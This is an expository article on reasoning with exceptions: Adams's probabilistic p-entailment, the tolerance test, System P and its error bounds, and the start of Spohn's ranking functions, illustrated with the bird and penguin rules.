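# Ordinal conditional functions and System Z: representing if-then rules with exceptions by degrees of firmness

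## Rules with exceptions and why ordinary logic mishandles them

Ordinal conditional functions and System Z are two formal methods for reasoning with rules that normally hold but have exceptions, such as "birds fly". An ordinal conditional function (most authors now say *ranking function*) gives each possible state of affairs a whole number that measures how surprising it would be. System Z computes one particular ranking from a list of rules. Both belong to the wider study of defeasible reasoning, in which premises support a conclusion well but later information can still overturn it. In *Nonmonotonic Logic*, Straßer (2025) finds such reasoning in medical diagnosis, the interpretation of experiments and everyday life.

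According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Aristotle distinguished generalizations that hold "for the most part" from the exceptionless ones of science, but logicians after him worked almost entirely on deduction. Epistemologists returned to generalizations with exceptions in the 1950s. Artificial intelligence researchers followed in the 1960s, because they wanted programs to draw sensible conclusions from incomplete information and found that existing logic didn't help.

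### How three true sentences abolish penguins

Logic textbooks translate "if A then B" as a *material implication*: a statement that is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. Take any animal, and translate three sentences about it in that way:

- if it is a bird, it flies;
- if it is a penguin, it is a bird;
- if it is a penguin, it does not fly.

Suppose an animal is a penguin. The second sentence implies that it is a bird, so the first implies that it flies, but the third implies that it does not. This is a contradiction, so the animal is not a penguin. The same argument applies to any animal, so the three sentences together imply that there are no penguins.

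The derivation is valid, and the three sentences are consistent, but they can all be true only if penguins do not exist. Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer (2026) give a similar example in *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming*. Read classically, the premises that men are mortal, that Socrates is a man and that Socrates is not mortal imply that there is no Socrates. *Classical Reasoning*, a student project page from the University of Cape Town, describes the problem as losing the ability to reason about penguins "in any meaningful sense".

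Adding "Tweety is a penguin" to the three sentences makes the premises inconsistent. In classical logic, everything follows from inconsistent premises, so we can conclude that Tweety flies, that Tweety does not fly, and even that Tweety has gills.

We want the new fact to cancel the old conclusion. Classical logic cannot do this because it is *monotonic*, which means that if a set of premises entails a conclusion, so does every larger set that contains those premises. Delgrande points out in *What's in a Default?* that this property suits geometry, where it would be absurd for further information to undo a proven theorem. In everyday reasoning, however, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then gives up that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin or a nestling. An inference is *nonmonotonic* when adding premises can remove its conclusion.

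Writing the exceptions into the rule, as in "birds that are not penguins fly", does not solve the problem, because ostriches, nestlings and birds with broken wings do not fly either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about laws of nature that have exceptions, a full statement would be hopelessly long, and nobody could write it, since we have not met many of the exceptions and perhaps cannot imagine them. Even a complete list would be of little use. To conclude that Tweety flies, one would first have to establish that Tweety is not a penguin, an ostrich, a nestling, injured and so on. "Birds fly" is useful because it lets someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird conclude that it flies.

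Around 1980 researchers in artificial intelligence proposed several logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, "birds fly" becomes an instruction to conclude that a bird flies if it is consistent to suppose that it does. This works well when nothing more is known about the bird, but less well when the bird is a penguin, as Weydert (2018) shows in *Default Entailment Course*. The rule for birds and the rule for penguins can then both apply, and whichever is applied first blocks the other, so the theory has two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which the penguin flies and one in which it doesn't. The user can stipulate that the penguin rule goes first. Delgrande notes that circumscription, John McCarthy's rival proposal from the same years, needs a similar supplement. Ranking functions and System Z come from other researchers, who wanted any such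 precedence to follow from what the rules mean.

### Worlds, and how a rule sorts them

The basic notion in that line of work is the *world*, an assignment of true or false to every basic proposition under discussion. Three propositions (it is a penguin, it is a bird, it flies) give eight worlds, and each further proposition doubles the number.

A *rule* is a statement of the form "if A, normally B", which allows exceptions. Goldszmidt and Pearl's *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (1996) says that a world *verifies* a rule when A and B are both true in that world, and *falsifies* the rule when A is true and B is false. A world in which A is false does neither. Here are the eight worlds with the three rules about penguins.

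| Penguin | Bird | Flies | "Birds fly" | "Penguins are birds" | "Penguins do not fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | verifies | verifies | falsifies |
| yes | yes | no | falsifies | verifies | verifies |
| yes | no | yes | neither | falsifies | falsifies |
| yes | no | no | neither | falsifies | verifies |
| no | yes | yes | verifies | neither | neither |
| no | yes | no | falsifies | neither | neither |
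| no | no | yes | neither | neither | neither |
| no | no | no | neither | neither | neither |

Classical logic rules out any world that falsifies even one rule. That leaves only the flying bird that is not a penguin and the two kinds of non-bird that are not penguins (flying and flightless), so penguins disappear again. But an ordinary penguin, which is a flightless bird, falsifies only "birds fly" and verifies the other two rules. This seems a much smaller violation than a penguin that flies and is not a bird. A less strict method can keep all eight worlds and treat a falsified rule as a reason to consider a world less plausible.

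A material implication is true whenever its if-part is false, so a trout makes "if it is a bird, it flies" true just as a swallow does. Under the threefold sorting, the trout is a "neither" entry and has no bearing on the rule.

Conditional probability leaves the trout out in the same way. The *conditional probability* of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that A and B are both true divided by the probability that A is true:

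P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), where P(A) is above zero.

On an imaginary island with 1,000 animals, 200 are birds, and 190 of the birds fly. Two of the ten flightless birds are penguins, and there are no other penguins. The probability that a randomly chosen animal flies, given that it is a bird, is 190/200, or 0.95. Given that it is a penguin, it is certain to be a bird and certain not to fly. So all three rules (birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly) correspond to high conditional probabilities, even though penguins exist. Conditional probability also allows conclusions to be withdrawn, since the probability of flight drops from 0.95 to zero when we learn that the bird is a penguin.

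Read as a material implication, "If it is a penguin, it flies" is true of every animal on the same island that is not a penguin. That is 998 animals in 1,000, so the statement has a probability of 0.998 although no penguin flies. The probability is high only because so few of the animals are penguins.

These are the reasons for reading "if A, normally B" as a claim that P(B | A) is high, but how high is disputed. The tradition behind System Z takes the probability to be arbitrarily close to one, which makes the exceptions negligible. Delgrande calls the reading on which all but an infinitesimal number of birds fly "simply wrong", since many birds do not fly and "birds fly" is still true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more extreme case from the linguistic literature, in which "birds fly" could stay true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird flightless.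 Both points count against reading the rule as a claim about how many birds fly. They count less against Goldszmidt and Pearl, who read a rule as a constraint on a reasoner's surprise. On learning that something is a bird, the reasoner must find it more surprising that it does not fly than that it does. They present the extreme probabilities as an approximation that keeps only orders of magnitude, and argue that most everyday decisions have fairly low stakes and do not need the full precision of the probability calculus.

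### General rules and particular observations

"Birds fly" describes how things normally go, while "Tweety is a bird" describes one individual on one occasion. Treating them as the same kind of information causes a good deal of confusion. Delgrande distinguishes asserting something about a domain from applying that assertion to an individual, and complains that most formal approaches blur the two.

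Goldszmidt and Pearl treat rules and observations differently. A rule is a requirement that every acceptable ranking of the worlds must meet, whatever other rules are present. An observation restricts attention to the worlds in which it is true, without changing those requirements. In the table above, "Tweety is a penguin" restricts us to the top four rows, while "penguins do not fly" helps determine which of those rows is the most plausible. A question therefore consists of what someone has observed and what they want to know, and asking it does not change the rules.

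A flightless Tweety therefore does not refute "birds fly", and a single observation can reverse an expectation without changing any general belief. In Goldszmidt and Pearl's example, the chance that a new, still-wrapped book is about astrology may be less than one in a million. If the reader opens the wrapping and sees a sign of the Zodiac, the chance rises to something like 0.999, even though the reader has learned nothing new about books in general.

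They also have a practical reason for separating rules from observations. If the rules are stable, a computer can work out their interactions once and then answer many questions about different individuals. If each observation were added as a new rule, the computer would have to redo that work every time.

### Five rules and four questions

To compare systems one needs a common example, and the literature has settled on birds. The version here comes from Goldszmidt and Pearl:

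1. Birds fly.
2. Penguins are birds.
3. Penguins do not fly.
4. Birds have wings.
5. Flying things are airborne.

All five rules are about a single unnamed individual, so "birds fly" abbreviates "if it is a bird, normally it flies". The rules use five basic propositions (bird, penguin, flies, has wings, is airborne), which give 32 possible worlds. The second rule, "penguins are birds", is unusual because a penguin that is not a bird would be impossible, not just exceptional. Many authors would write it as a strict implication, which allows no exceptions. Goldszmidt and Pearl leave out strict rules for simplicity and treat it like the other four.

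Four questions separate the systems from one another:

1. Do penguins that are birds fly?
2. Do red birds fly?
3. Do penguins have wings?
4. Suppose that members of some unrelated class C also normally fly. Does a penguin that is a C fly?

The question about penguins that are birds tests *specificity*, the principle that a rule about a narrower class overrides a conflicting rule about a wider one. Under this principle, the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds. Specificity is widely accepted, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Pollock rejected it as a general principle and kept it only for certain statistical arguments. A system can include specificity as a separate instruction or derive it from the meaning of the rules.

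Red birds raise the problem of irrelevance. Most people would say that colour makes no difference to whether a bird flies, but this does not follow from the five rules, none of which mentions colour. On the island above, the eight flightless birds that are not penguins might be exactly the red ones, and the proportion of birds that fly would still be 0.95. Concluding that red birds fly therefore requires a further assumption, perhaps that properties the rules do not mention make no difference. A formal system has to state that assumption precisely enough for us to see what other conclusions it allows.

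Whether penguins have wings depends on whether a class that is exceptional in one respect still inherits the other properties normal for the larger class. Penguins are abnormal birds with respect to flight, but Delgrande points out that they surely have feathers, because birds do. Yet if "birds have feathers" means that the *normal* bird has feathers, nothing follows about penguins, which are not normal birds. Delgrande cites the linguists Gregory Carlson and Francis Jeffry Pelletier, who remark that every human being is presumably exceptional in some way. If one exception cancelled everything that is normal for a class, rules about people would apply to nobody.

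The class C in the last question needs a sixth rule, "Cs fly". C might be the animals that perform in a flying display. No rule makes penguins a kind of C or Cs a kind of penguin, so neither class is narrower and specificity can't decide between the rules. Goldszmidt and Pearl discuss a familiar conflict of the same kind, in which Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A system might follow either rule or decline to answer. If it follows one, the question is what in the rules could justify that choice.

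### Who built the tradition

The American philosopher Ernest Adams began this line of work in 1966 with a logic in which a rule stands for a conditional probability close to one, and he developed it fully in a 1975 book. Wolfgang Spohn, a German philosopher, started from the theory of belief. He worked out ordinal conditional functions in 1983 and published them in English in 1988, as a model of what a person believes and how firmly. Spohn saw that the numbers in his model behaved like infinitesimal probabilities but, according to Goldszmidt and Pearl, considered the similarity formal and of little conceptual interest. In 1990 Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published System Z, which ranks each rule by whether the other rules tolerate it, that is, whether some world verifies it and falsifies none of them. This ordering was already implicit in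 one of Adams's constructions. Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor gave the standard account of what they called rational closure in 1992. They started from abstract principles of inference, but their method yields the same conclusions as Pearl's. In 1996 Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl extended System Z to rules of differing strength and to rules about causes.

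## Adams: rules as conditional probabilities close to one

The reading of a rule as a high conditional probability began with inferences that are valid in textbook logic but that nobody would draw. *The Logic of Conditionals* (Adams 1965), a forerunner of the 1966 paper, gives the example of inferring from "John will be on the ten o'clock plane" that "if he isn't on it, he will be on the eleven o'clock." This is valid when "if" is read as material implication, because the premise makes the if-part of the conclusion false. But suppose John has sent a telegram saying that he will come at ten or, failing that, at two. The telegram justifies accepting the premise and rejecting the conclusion.

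Adams doubted that "true" has any clear ordinary sense for a conditional whose if-part turns out false, but people know how to settle bets on conditionals. A bet on "if A, B" wins if A and B are both true, loses if A is true and B false, and lapses if A is false. These are the cases in which a world verifies the rule, falsifies it or does neither. Adams required that a good bet be much more likely to win than to lose, which holds exactly when P(B | A) is close to one. Requiring that it probably win would be too strict, since it can win only if A is true, and requiring only that it probably not lose would be too lax. Adams's example is a bet that the Chinese, if they reach the moon first, will plant rice paddies there. Such a bet would hardly ever lose, but only because it would nearly always lapse.

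### From "close to one" to a definition

Let the *error* of the rule "if A, normally B" be the probability of an exception, P(not B | A). To say that the error is at most some small positive number ε (the Greek letter epsilon) is to say that

P(B | A) ≥ 1 − ε.

Fixing ε once and for all, at 0.05 for instance, causes trouble, because a conclusion drawn from several rules can have a larger error than any of them. Adams left ε open and asked whether we can make a conclusion as probable as we like by making the rules probable enough. A set of rules *p-entails* the conclusion "if C, normally D" when the following holds:

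For every ε > 0 there is an ε′ > 0 such that any probability distribution that gives each rule in the set an error of at most ε′ also gives the conclusion an error of at most ε.

The order of the quantifiers matters. Someone first names the largest error they will accept in the conclusion, say 0.01. We must then find an error for the rules, perhaps 0.005, that guarantees the conclusion stays within that limit. This must hold for every distribution that meets the condition, however unrealistic. For now, we consider only distributions that give the if-part of every rule a probability above zero, so that all the conditional probabilities exist.

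### When rules can all be probable together

A set of rules is *consistent* when, for every ε > 0, some distribution gives all of them errors of at most ε. The rules "if A, B" and "if A, not B" are inconsistent in this sense, because P(B | A) and P(not B | A) add up to one, so one of them is at most a half. Read as material implications, they are consistent in classical logic, since both are true whenever A is false. The penguin rules are consistent in the probabilistic sense. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1989), in *Deciding Consistency of Databases Containing Defeasible and Strict Information*, present this notion of consistency as what separates rule sets that describe exceptions from those that contain an outright contradiction.

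We can test whether a set of rules is consistent using only worlds, which avoids the impossible task of checking every probability distribution. A set of rules *tolerates* a rule when some world verifies that rule and falsifies no rule in the set. Goldszmidt and Pearl credit Adams with the theorem that a set of rules is consistent exactly when every non-empty subset contains a rule that the subset tolerates.

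The condition is necessary because the rules in a subset that tolerates none of its members cannot all have arbitrarily small errors. Suppose the subset has n rules, and let U be the proposition that at least one of their if-parts is true. Every world in U verifies or falsifies at least one rule, and if it verifies one, it must falsify another, since the subset tolerates none. So every world in U falsifies at least one rule. If each rule had an error of at most ε, the worlds that falsify it would have a probability of at most ε × P(U). Together, the worlds that falsify the n rules would have a probability of at most nε × P(U). Since they include every world in U, this must be at least P(U), so ε must be at least 1/n. For the pair "if A, B" and "if A, not B", n is two, so ε must be at least a half.

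The condition is also sufficient, as the five bird rules illustrate. A flying, winged, airborne bird that is not a penguin verifies "birds fly", "birds have wings" and "flying things are airborne", and falsifies none of the five rules. The full set therefore tolerates these three rules, and we set them aside. The remaining two, "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly", tolerate each other, because a flightless penguin that is a bird verifies both. We then give a small probability η to the world of a winged, flightless penguin that is a bird and is not airborne, and the rest to the world of the flying bird. "Birds fly" has an error of η, and the other four rules have no error. We can make all five rules as probable as we like by shrinking η.

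Goldszmidt and Pearl turn this into a general procedure. Find all the rules that the set tolerates, remove them, and repeat with what is left. If rules remain and the remaining set tolerates none of them, the original set is inconsistent. A set of n rules has 2ⁿ subsets, but the procedure needs only about n² checks of whether some world makes a given formula true. (Pearl's System Z later used the order in which the rules leave as a ranking of the rules.)

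### Testing a conclusion by adding its opposite

The same procedure decides whether a rule follows from a consistent set of rules, because such a set p-entails "if C, normally D" exactly when adding the opposite rule, "if C, normally not D", makes it inconsistent.

Take the conclusion that penguins that are birds do not fly. Its opposite is "penguins that are birds fly", which we add to the five rules. The flying bird again verifies the three rules that are not about penguins and falsifies nothing, so those three leave. Three rules remain:

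- penguins are birds;
- penguins do not fly;
- penguins that are birds fly.

A world can verify one of these rules only if it contains a penguin. If the penguin is not a bird, the world falsifies the first rule. If it is a bird that flies, the world falsifies the second rule, and if it is a bird that does not fly, the world falsifies the third. So none of the remaining rules is tolerated by the others, which makes the enlarged set inconsistent, and the conclusion follows. Adding "penguins that are birds do not fly" instead leaves the set consistent, so the contrary conclusion does not follow. The test does not require users to stipulate that the penguin rule takes precedence over the bird rule, as Reiter's default logic does.

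The counting argument of the previous section explains the theorem and also gives an explicit ε′. Suppose the opposite rule makes the set inconsistent. Then some subset, made up of the opposite rule and n of the original rules, tolerates none of its members. Let U again be the proposition that at least one of their if-parts is true, so that every world in U falsifies at least one of them. If the original rules have errors of at most ε′, the worlds that falsify them have a total probability of at most nε′ × P(U). The remaining worlds in U must falsify the opposite rule, and those are worlds in which C and D are both true. Hence

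P(C and D) ≥ (1 − nε′) × P(U) ≥ (1 − nε′) × P(C),

so P(D | C) is at least 1 − nε′. Choosing ε′ = ε/n satisfies the definition. For penguins that are birds, n is two, so if "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" each have an error of one per cent, the conclusion has an error of at most two per cent. In the other direction, if adding the opposite rule leaves the set consistent, some distributions make the original rules and the opposite rule as probable as we like. In those distributions the conclusion is improbable, so the rules do not p-entail it.

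The bird rules also p-entail some less obvious conclusions, such as that birds are normally not penguins, and even that an animal we know nothing about is normally not a penguin. Any penguin is either a penguin that isn't a bird, a penguin that flies, or a bird that doesn't fly. If the first three rules have errors of at most ε, each of these cases has a probability of at most ε, so the probability that an animal is a penguin is at most 3ε. Under material implication, the same reasoning proved that there are no penguins, but here it proves only that they are rare. This is correct for the island of 1,000 animals with its two penguins. In an Antarctic colony where most birds are penguins, the three rules could not all be highly probable.

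### The principles of System P

We can also derive conclusions step by step, without searching through worlds, by using a small set of inference principles called System P. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor set out these principles in 1990 in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*. In the table, A → B means "if A, normally B", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
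|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A → A | If A, normally A. |
| Left logical equivalence | From A → C infer B → C, if A and B are logically equivalent | Rewording the if-part makes no difference. |
| Right weakening | From A → B infer A → C, if B logically implies C | What follows logically from a normal consequence is a normal consequence too. |
| And | From A → B and A → C infer A → (B ∧ C) | Two things that are each normal are normal together. |
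| Cautious monotony | From A → B and A → C infer (A ∧ B) → C | Learning something expected leaves other expectations in place. |
| Or | From A → C and B → C infer (A ∨ B) → C | What is normal in each of two cases is normal when at least one of them holds. |

Cautious monotony settles the penguin question in one step: penguins are birds, penguins do not fly, so penguins that are birds do not fly.

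Kraus and colleagues started from a reasoner who regards some states of affairs as more normal than others, and who concludes whatever is true in all the most normal states that fit the facts. Although they were not thinking mainly about probability, the principles that characterize this reasoning turned out to be those of Adams's logic. Adams had already listed eight inference patterns in 1965 and reported that they suffice to derive every p-entailed conclusion from a finite set of premises. The agreement between two such different starting points is a good reason to take the principles seriously.

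Kraus and colleagues also defend the principles by example. If we expect rain tonight and also expect the horse Fireball to win tomorrow, we should expect Fireball to win even if it does rain. Their example for Or is a party that is normally great if John comes and normally great if Cathy comes. Someone who hears that at least one of them is coming should expect a great party. They admit that Or fails if "if A, normally B" means "if A is all I know, I may suppose B". Knowing that A is true might be a sign of something unusual, and so might knowing that A is false, but knowing only that A is either true or false is not such a sign. They answer that such a rule is about what someone knows, and that its if-part should mention this knowledge explicitly. This seems right, since the bird rules are about birds and not about anyone's knowledge of birds.

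### How errors grow

P-entailment is about errors that shrink towards zero, but real rules have errors of a definite size. For three of the principles, a line or two of algebra shows how large the conclusion's error can be when both premises have errors of at most ε.

For And, the conclusion fails only if B fails or C fails, so

P(not (B ∧ C) | A) ≤ P(not B | A) + P(not C | A) ≤ 2ε.

For cautious monotony, we restrict attention to the A-worlds in which B is true. They contain no more exceptions to C than the A-worlds as a whole, and they make up at least 1 − ε of them:

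P(not C | A ∧ B) ≤ P(not C | A) / P(B | A) ≤ ε / (1 − ε).

For Or, the exceptions among the A-worlds have a probability of at most ε × P(A), and those among the B-worlds at most ε × P(B). Neither P(A) nor P(B) can exceed P(A ∨ B), so

P(not C | A ∨ B) ≤ (ε × P(A) + ε × P(B)) / P(A ∨ B) ≤ 2ε.

The bound for Or is slightly looser than necessary. In *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P*, Gilio computes the exact limits. When both premises have error ε, the limit for Or is 2ε/(1 + ε). An example with eleven people reaches this limit for ε = 0.1. Suppose nine play both chess and bridge and are punctual, one plays only chess and is late, and one plays only bridge and is late. One in ten chess players is late, and so is one in ten bridge players, but two of the eleven people are late, or 18.2 per cent.

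| Principle | Largest possible error | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious monotony | ε / (1 − ε) | 0.111 | 0.0101 |
| And | 2ε | 0.200 | 0.0200 |
| Or, simple bound | 2ε | 0.200 | 0.0200 |
| Or, exact bound | 2ε / (1 + ε) | 0.182 | 0.0198 |

Each step of inference may lower the guaranteed probability only a little, but several steps together can lower it a lot. Gilio gives five rules about a party, four of which bear on whether Linda comes. If Linda comes, the party is normally great (error at most 0.05) and Steve normally comes (0.2). If both come, the party is normally quiet (0.1). Quiet parties are normally not great (0.2). If Linda came, the party would therefore normally be both great and quiet. Since quiet parties are normally not great, the rules p-entail that Linda normally stays away. Yet Gilio, applying the principles one after another, can guarantee only a probability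 of 0.47 that she does. Part of the loss comes from adding up errors step by step, and a direct calculation gives a better guarantee. At least 67 per cent of the parties with Linda are both great and quiet, but at most 20 per cent of all parties are, so Linda comes to at most 30 per cent of them. The resulting guarantee of 0.70 is still weaker than the one for any single rule.

### Chaining, strengthening and contraposition

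System P lacks three patterns that are valid for material implication, and counting the animals on the island shows why. Of the 200 birds there, 190 fly, and the two penguins are among the ten that do not.

*Chaining* infers "if A, C" from "if A, B" and "if B, C". It fails for the penguins, because all of them are birds and 95 per cent of the birds fly, but no penguin flies. *Strengthening the antecedent* infers "if A and B, C" from "if A, C". It fails for the penguins too, because it infers "birds that are penguins fly" from "birds fly". Making the premises more probable does not prevent either failure. If the island had 20,000 birds and only the two penguins were flightless, "birds fly" would have an error of 0.0001, but the probability that a penguin flies would still be zero. No choice of ε′ therefore gives the guarantee that p-entailment requires.

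Adams's counterexample to chaining is an election between Brown and Smith. If Brown wins, Smith will retire to private life, and if Smith dies before the election, Brown will win. It doesn't follow that if Smith dies before the election, he will retire. System P allows a weaker form of chaining, *cut*, which infers "if A, C" from "if A, B" and "if A and B, C". Cut doesn't support the conclusion about Smith, because its second premise would be that Smith will retire if he dies before the election and Brown wins, which nobody would accept.

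*Contraposition* is the inference from "if A, B" to "if not B, not A". If none of the island's 800 other animals flies, then 800 of its 810 flightless animals are not birds, so the contrapositive of "birds fly" has a probability of 0.988 and the island is not a counterexample. An aviary with one tortoise and 1,000 birds, 990 of which fly, is a counterexample. "Birds fly" has a probability of 0.99 there, but only one of the 11 flightless animals is not a bird, so the contrapositive has a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09. If the aviary instead has 100,000 birds, ten of them flightless, the probability of "birds fly" rises to 0.9999 and that of the contrapositive stays at 1/11.

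Contraposition fails in the aviary because nearly everything there flies. Adams showed that whenever "if A, B" is highly probable and its contrapositive is not, B is highly probable by itself. English speakers tend to mark these cases with "even if". "The game will be played even if it rains" does not suggest that, if there is no game, it will not have rained. Adams used this to explain why contraposition looks so natural. People seldom say a plain "if A, B" when they could have asserted B, so the cases in which the inference fails seldom come up. Philosophers had widely rejected chaining and contraposition for "if it were" conditionals. In *Dynamic Probabilistic Entailment*, van Rooij and Mirabile (2022) consider Adams's case against them convincing for ordinary "if it is" conditionals too.

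Adding contraposition to System P brings back strengthening the antecedent, which makes exceptions impossible again. From "birds fly", contraposition gives "what does not fly is not a bird". By right weakening, what does not fly is not both a bird and a penguin. A second contraposition then gives "birds that are penguins fly". Adams found that adding any one of the three patterns to the valid ones restores all the inferences of classical logic.

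### Probabilities of exactly one

The definitions so far leave out if-parts with probability zero, for which the ratio P(A and B)/P(A) is undefined. Adams (1965) stipulated that P(B | A) is one in that case. Pfeifer (2019), in *Probability Logic*, objects that P(not B | A) would then be one as well, although the two probabilities should add up to one. Adams had called the stipulation arbitrary and expected any alternative to have equally serious drawbacks.

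The *coherence approach*, which builds on the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, avoids the problem by treating conditional probability as basic. P(B | A) is the price at which someone would buy or sell a conditional bet that pays one unit if A and B are both true, pays nothing if A is true and B is false, and refunds the price if A is false. A set of prices is *coherent* if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. A price for the conditional bet makes sense even when P(A) is zero, provided A is not a logical contradiction.

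Rules can now have a conditional probability of exactly one. If P(flies | bird), P(bird | penguin) and P(does not fly | penguin) are all one, the bound of 3ε on the probability of a penguin becomes zero, but the prices for bets on penguins are still coherent, and P(flies | penguin) is zero. Penguins are still possible, since a proposition can have a probability of zero without being a contradiction. Gilio shows that a set of rules is consistent in Adams's sense exactly when it is coherent to give every rule a probability of one. A conclusion follows exactly when it is incoherent to give a probability of one to all the rules and to the opposite of the conclusion. This approach reproduces p-entailment without shrinking errors, but it treats conditional probabilities as separate inputs that the unconditional ones no longer determine.

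Pfeifer calls chaining, strengthening and contraposition *probabilistically non-informative*, meaning that the conclusion can have any probability from zero to one, whatever the probabilities of the premises. The same holds for inferring "if the moon is made of green cheese, the sun will shine in Vienna" from "the sun will shine in Vienna". Under the ratio definition, if the premise was certain, the conclusion would have a probability of one, or an undefined probability if its if-part had a probability of zero. Under the coherence approach, the conclusion can have any probability even when the premise is certain, because the if-part may have a probability of zero.

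### A weaker contraposition

Since contraposition fails when B is nearly certain, a premise that rules this out might repair it. Freund, Lehmann and Morris proposed a rule of this kind, *Weak Contraposition*, in 1991. Suppose that students who study hard normally pass the exam, and that it is not the case that students normally pass. Then a student who fails normally did not study hard. Castronovo, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Probabilistic Weak Contraposition*, work out how probable such a conclusion must be. They write x for P(B | A) and y for P(not B). If x + y is greater than one, then

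P(not A | not B) ≥ (x + y − 1) / (xy),

and otherwise the premises guarantee nothing.

For x = 0.9 and y = 0.2, the bound is about 0.56, which can be derived by counting. Of 900 candidates, 180 failed and 720 passed. The number of hard workers among the failures is largest if everyone who passed had studied hard. Those 720 are then 90 per cent of the hard workers, so 800 candidates studied hard and 80 of them failed. The other 100 failures did not study hard, and 100/180 is about 0.56. The aviary example also meets the bound exactly, because everything that flies there is a bird. With x = 0.99 and y = 11/1001, the formula gives 1/11.

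Castronovo and colleagues read a rule as a conditional probability of exactly one, and the denial of a rule as a conditional probability below one. If x is exactly one, any positive y makes the conclusion certain, but if x is only close to one, the error of the first premise must also be small compared with y. With x = 0.99 and y = 0.02, the conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only 0.51. For real rules, then, the reliability of the inference depends on how the number of hard-working students who fail compares with the number of failures overall.

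### What p-entailment leaves undecided

Of the four questions about birds, p-entailment settles only the one about penguins that are birds. We can add either "red birds fly" or "red birds do not fly" to the five rules and the set remains consistent, so neither conclusion follows. If we add "red birds do not fly", a flying bird that is not red still verifies "birds fly" without falsifying any rule, and a red, flightless penguin verifies all the rules that remain after the first round. The same test leaves open whether penguins have wings and whether a penguin that belongs to the unrelated class C flies. It even leaves open whether birds are airborne, although birds fly and flying things are airborne, because that inference is a case of chaining.

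This is much less than most people would conclude from the five rules. According to Goldszmidt and Pearl, Pearl defends p-entailment on the grounds that it gives all the conclusions that are safe in a definite sense, and that every system for reasoning with exceptions ought to include them as a core. A conclusion follows only if its opposite contradicts some of the rules. Adding rules cannot remove that contradiction, so no conclusion is lost as long as the enlarged set is consistent. New information about an individual can still reverse an expectation, because it changes the if-part of the question.

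Whether red birds fly remains undecided for the same reason. The rule "red birds do not fly" is consistent with the existing rules, so a system that never withdraws a conclusion when it receives a new rule cannot conclude that red birds fly. A system that does conclude this must withdraw it if someone adds that rule.

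## Spohn: ranking functions and degrees of firmness

Adams's logic derives conclusions from rules. Wolfgang Spohn started instead from a person's beliefs and asked how they should change when the person learns something. In *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, he contrasts two branches of the theory of belief. Probability theory gives every proposition a degree of belief and has a well-developed account of learning. The theory of plain belief, in which people hold a proposition true, hold it false or have no opinion, had no comparable account.

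In the simplest model of plain belief, a person has ruled out some worlds and believes whatever is true in all the others. Suppose the person learns A. If A is true in some of the remaining worlds, the person keeps those and rules out the rest. But if A is false in all of them, the model doesn't determine what to believe besides A.

Ordering the worlds fills this gap. Suppose we know that Tweety is a bird, and we arrange the four possibilities from least to most surprising:

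1. an ordinary flying bird;
2. a flightless penguin;
3. a flightless bird of another kind;
4. a flying penguin.

After we learn A, we believe whatever is true in the least surprising worlds where A holds. For example, at first we believe that Tweety is an ordinary flying bird, but if we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we conclude that it doesn't fly.

This method handles one surprise, but it produces only a set of worlds, without the new ordering needed to handle a second. Spohn found only one earlier author, William Harper, who had clearly recognized this problem.

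### Two update rules that fail

Spohn considers two ways to produce the new ordering. A strong rule moves every A-world ahead of every other world and otherwise leaves the order alone. A weak rule moves only the least surprising A-worlds to the front. If someone tells us that Tweety is a penguin, the two rules give these results:

| Place | Strong rule | Weak rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flightless penguin | flightless penguin |
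| 2 | flying penguin | ordinary flying bird |
| 3 | ordinary flying bird | other flightless bird |
| 4 | other flightless bird | flying penguin |

Tweety then takes off. Under the strong rule, we must conclude that Tweety is a flying penguin, even if we heard that it was a penguin only in a casual remark. Under the weak rule, we must conclude that Tweety is not a penguin, even if an ornithologist told us that it was. The strong rule makes us hold all information too firmly, while the weak rule makes us give it up as soon as a single consequence turns out false.

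Spohn also objects that we cannot undo these changes. Suppose our informant withdraws the remark and says that Tweety is not a penguin. The strong rule then puts both kinds of non-penguin first, so the flightless penguin, which started in second place, ends up in third. The weak rule restores the original order in this case, but not in others. If someone has no opinion about A, worlds where A is true and worlds where A is false are tied for first place. Learning A separates them, and since both rules can break ties but never create them, no later information can restore the original state.

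The strong rule also makes the order in which information arrives matter when it shouldn't. Suppose we have no opinion about whether the train is late or whether it is raining, so all four combinations are tied. If we hear that the train is late and then that it is raining, the rule ranks the combinations, from most to least plausible, as both, rain only, late train only, neither. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, "late train only" comes before "rain only". If we hear both at once, the three combinations other than "both" stay tied. So if we later find out that one of two successive reports was false, the rule makes us reject whichever came first. Spohn grants that order can matter when pieces of information conflict, but normally information just accumulates.

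Spohn draws two lessons from this. First, an update has to specify how firmly we accept the new information, because no single degree of firmness is right for all cases. Second, the ordering has to record the gaps between worlds. The strong rule cannot be undone because it removes the positions that worlds have left empty, so we no longer know how far apart the worlds were.

### Ranks, belief and firmness

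A *ranking function*, written κ (the Greek letter kappa), assigns a whole number to each world, and assigns 0 to at least one world. Spohn originally used ordinals, which continue past all the whole numbers, and suggested that they might represent beliefs that someone keeps however much counter-evidence arrives. Whole numbers are enough for everything below. Here is a ranking of the four Tweety worlds, in which no world has rank 3:

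| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| ordinary flying bird | 0 |
| flightless penguin | 1 |
| other flightless bird | 2 |
| flying penguin | 4 |

The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true:

κ(A) = the minimum of κ(w) over all worlds w in which A is true.

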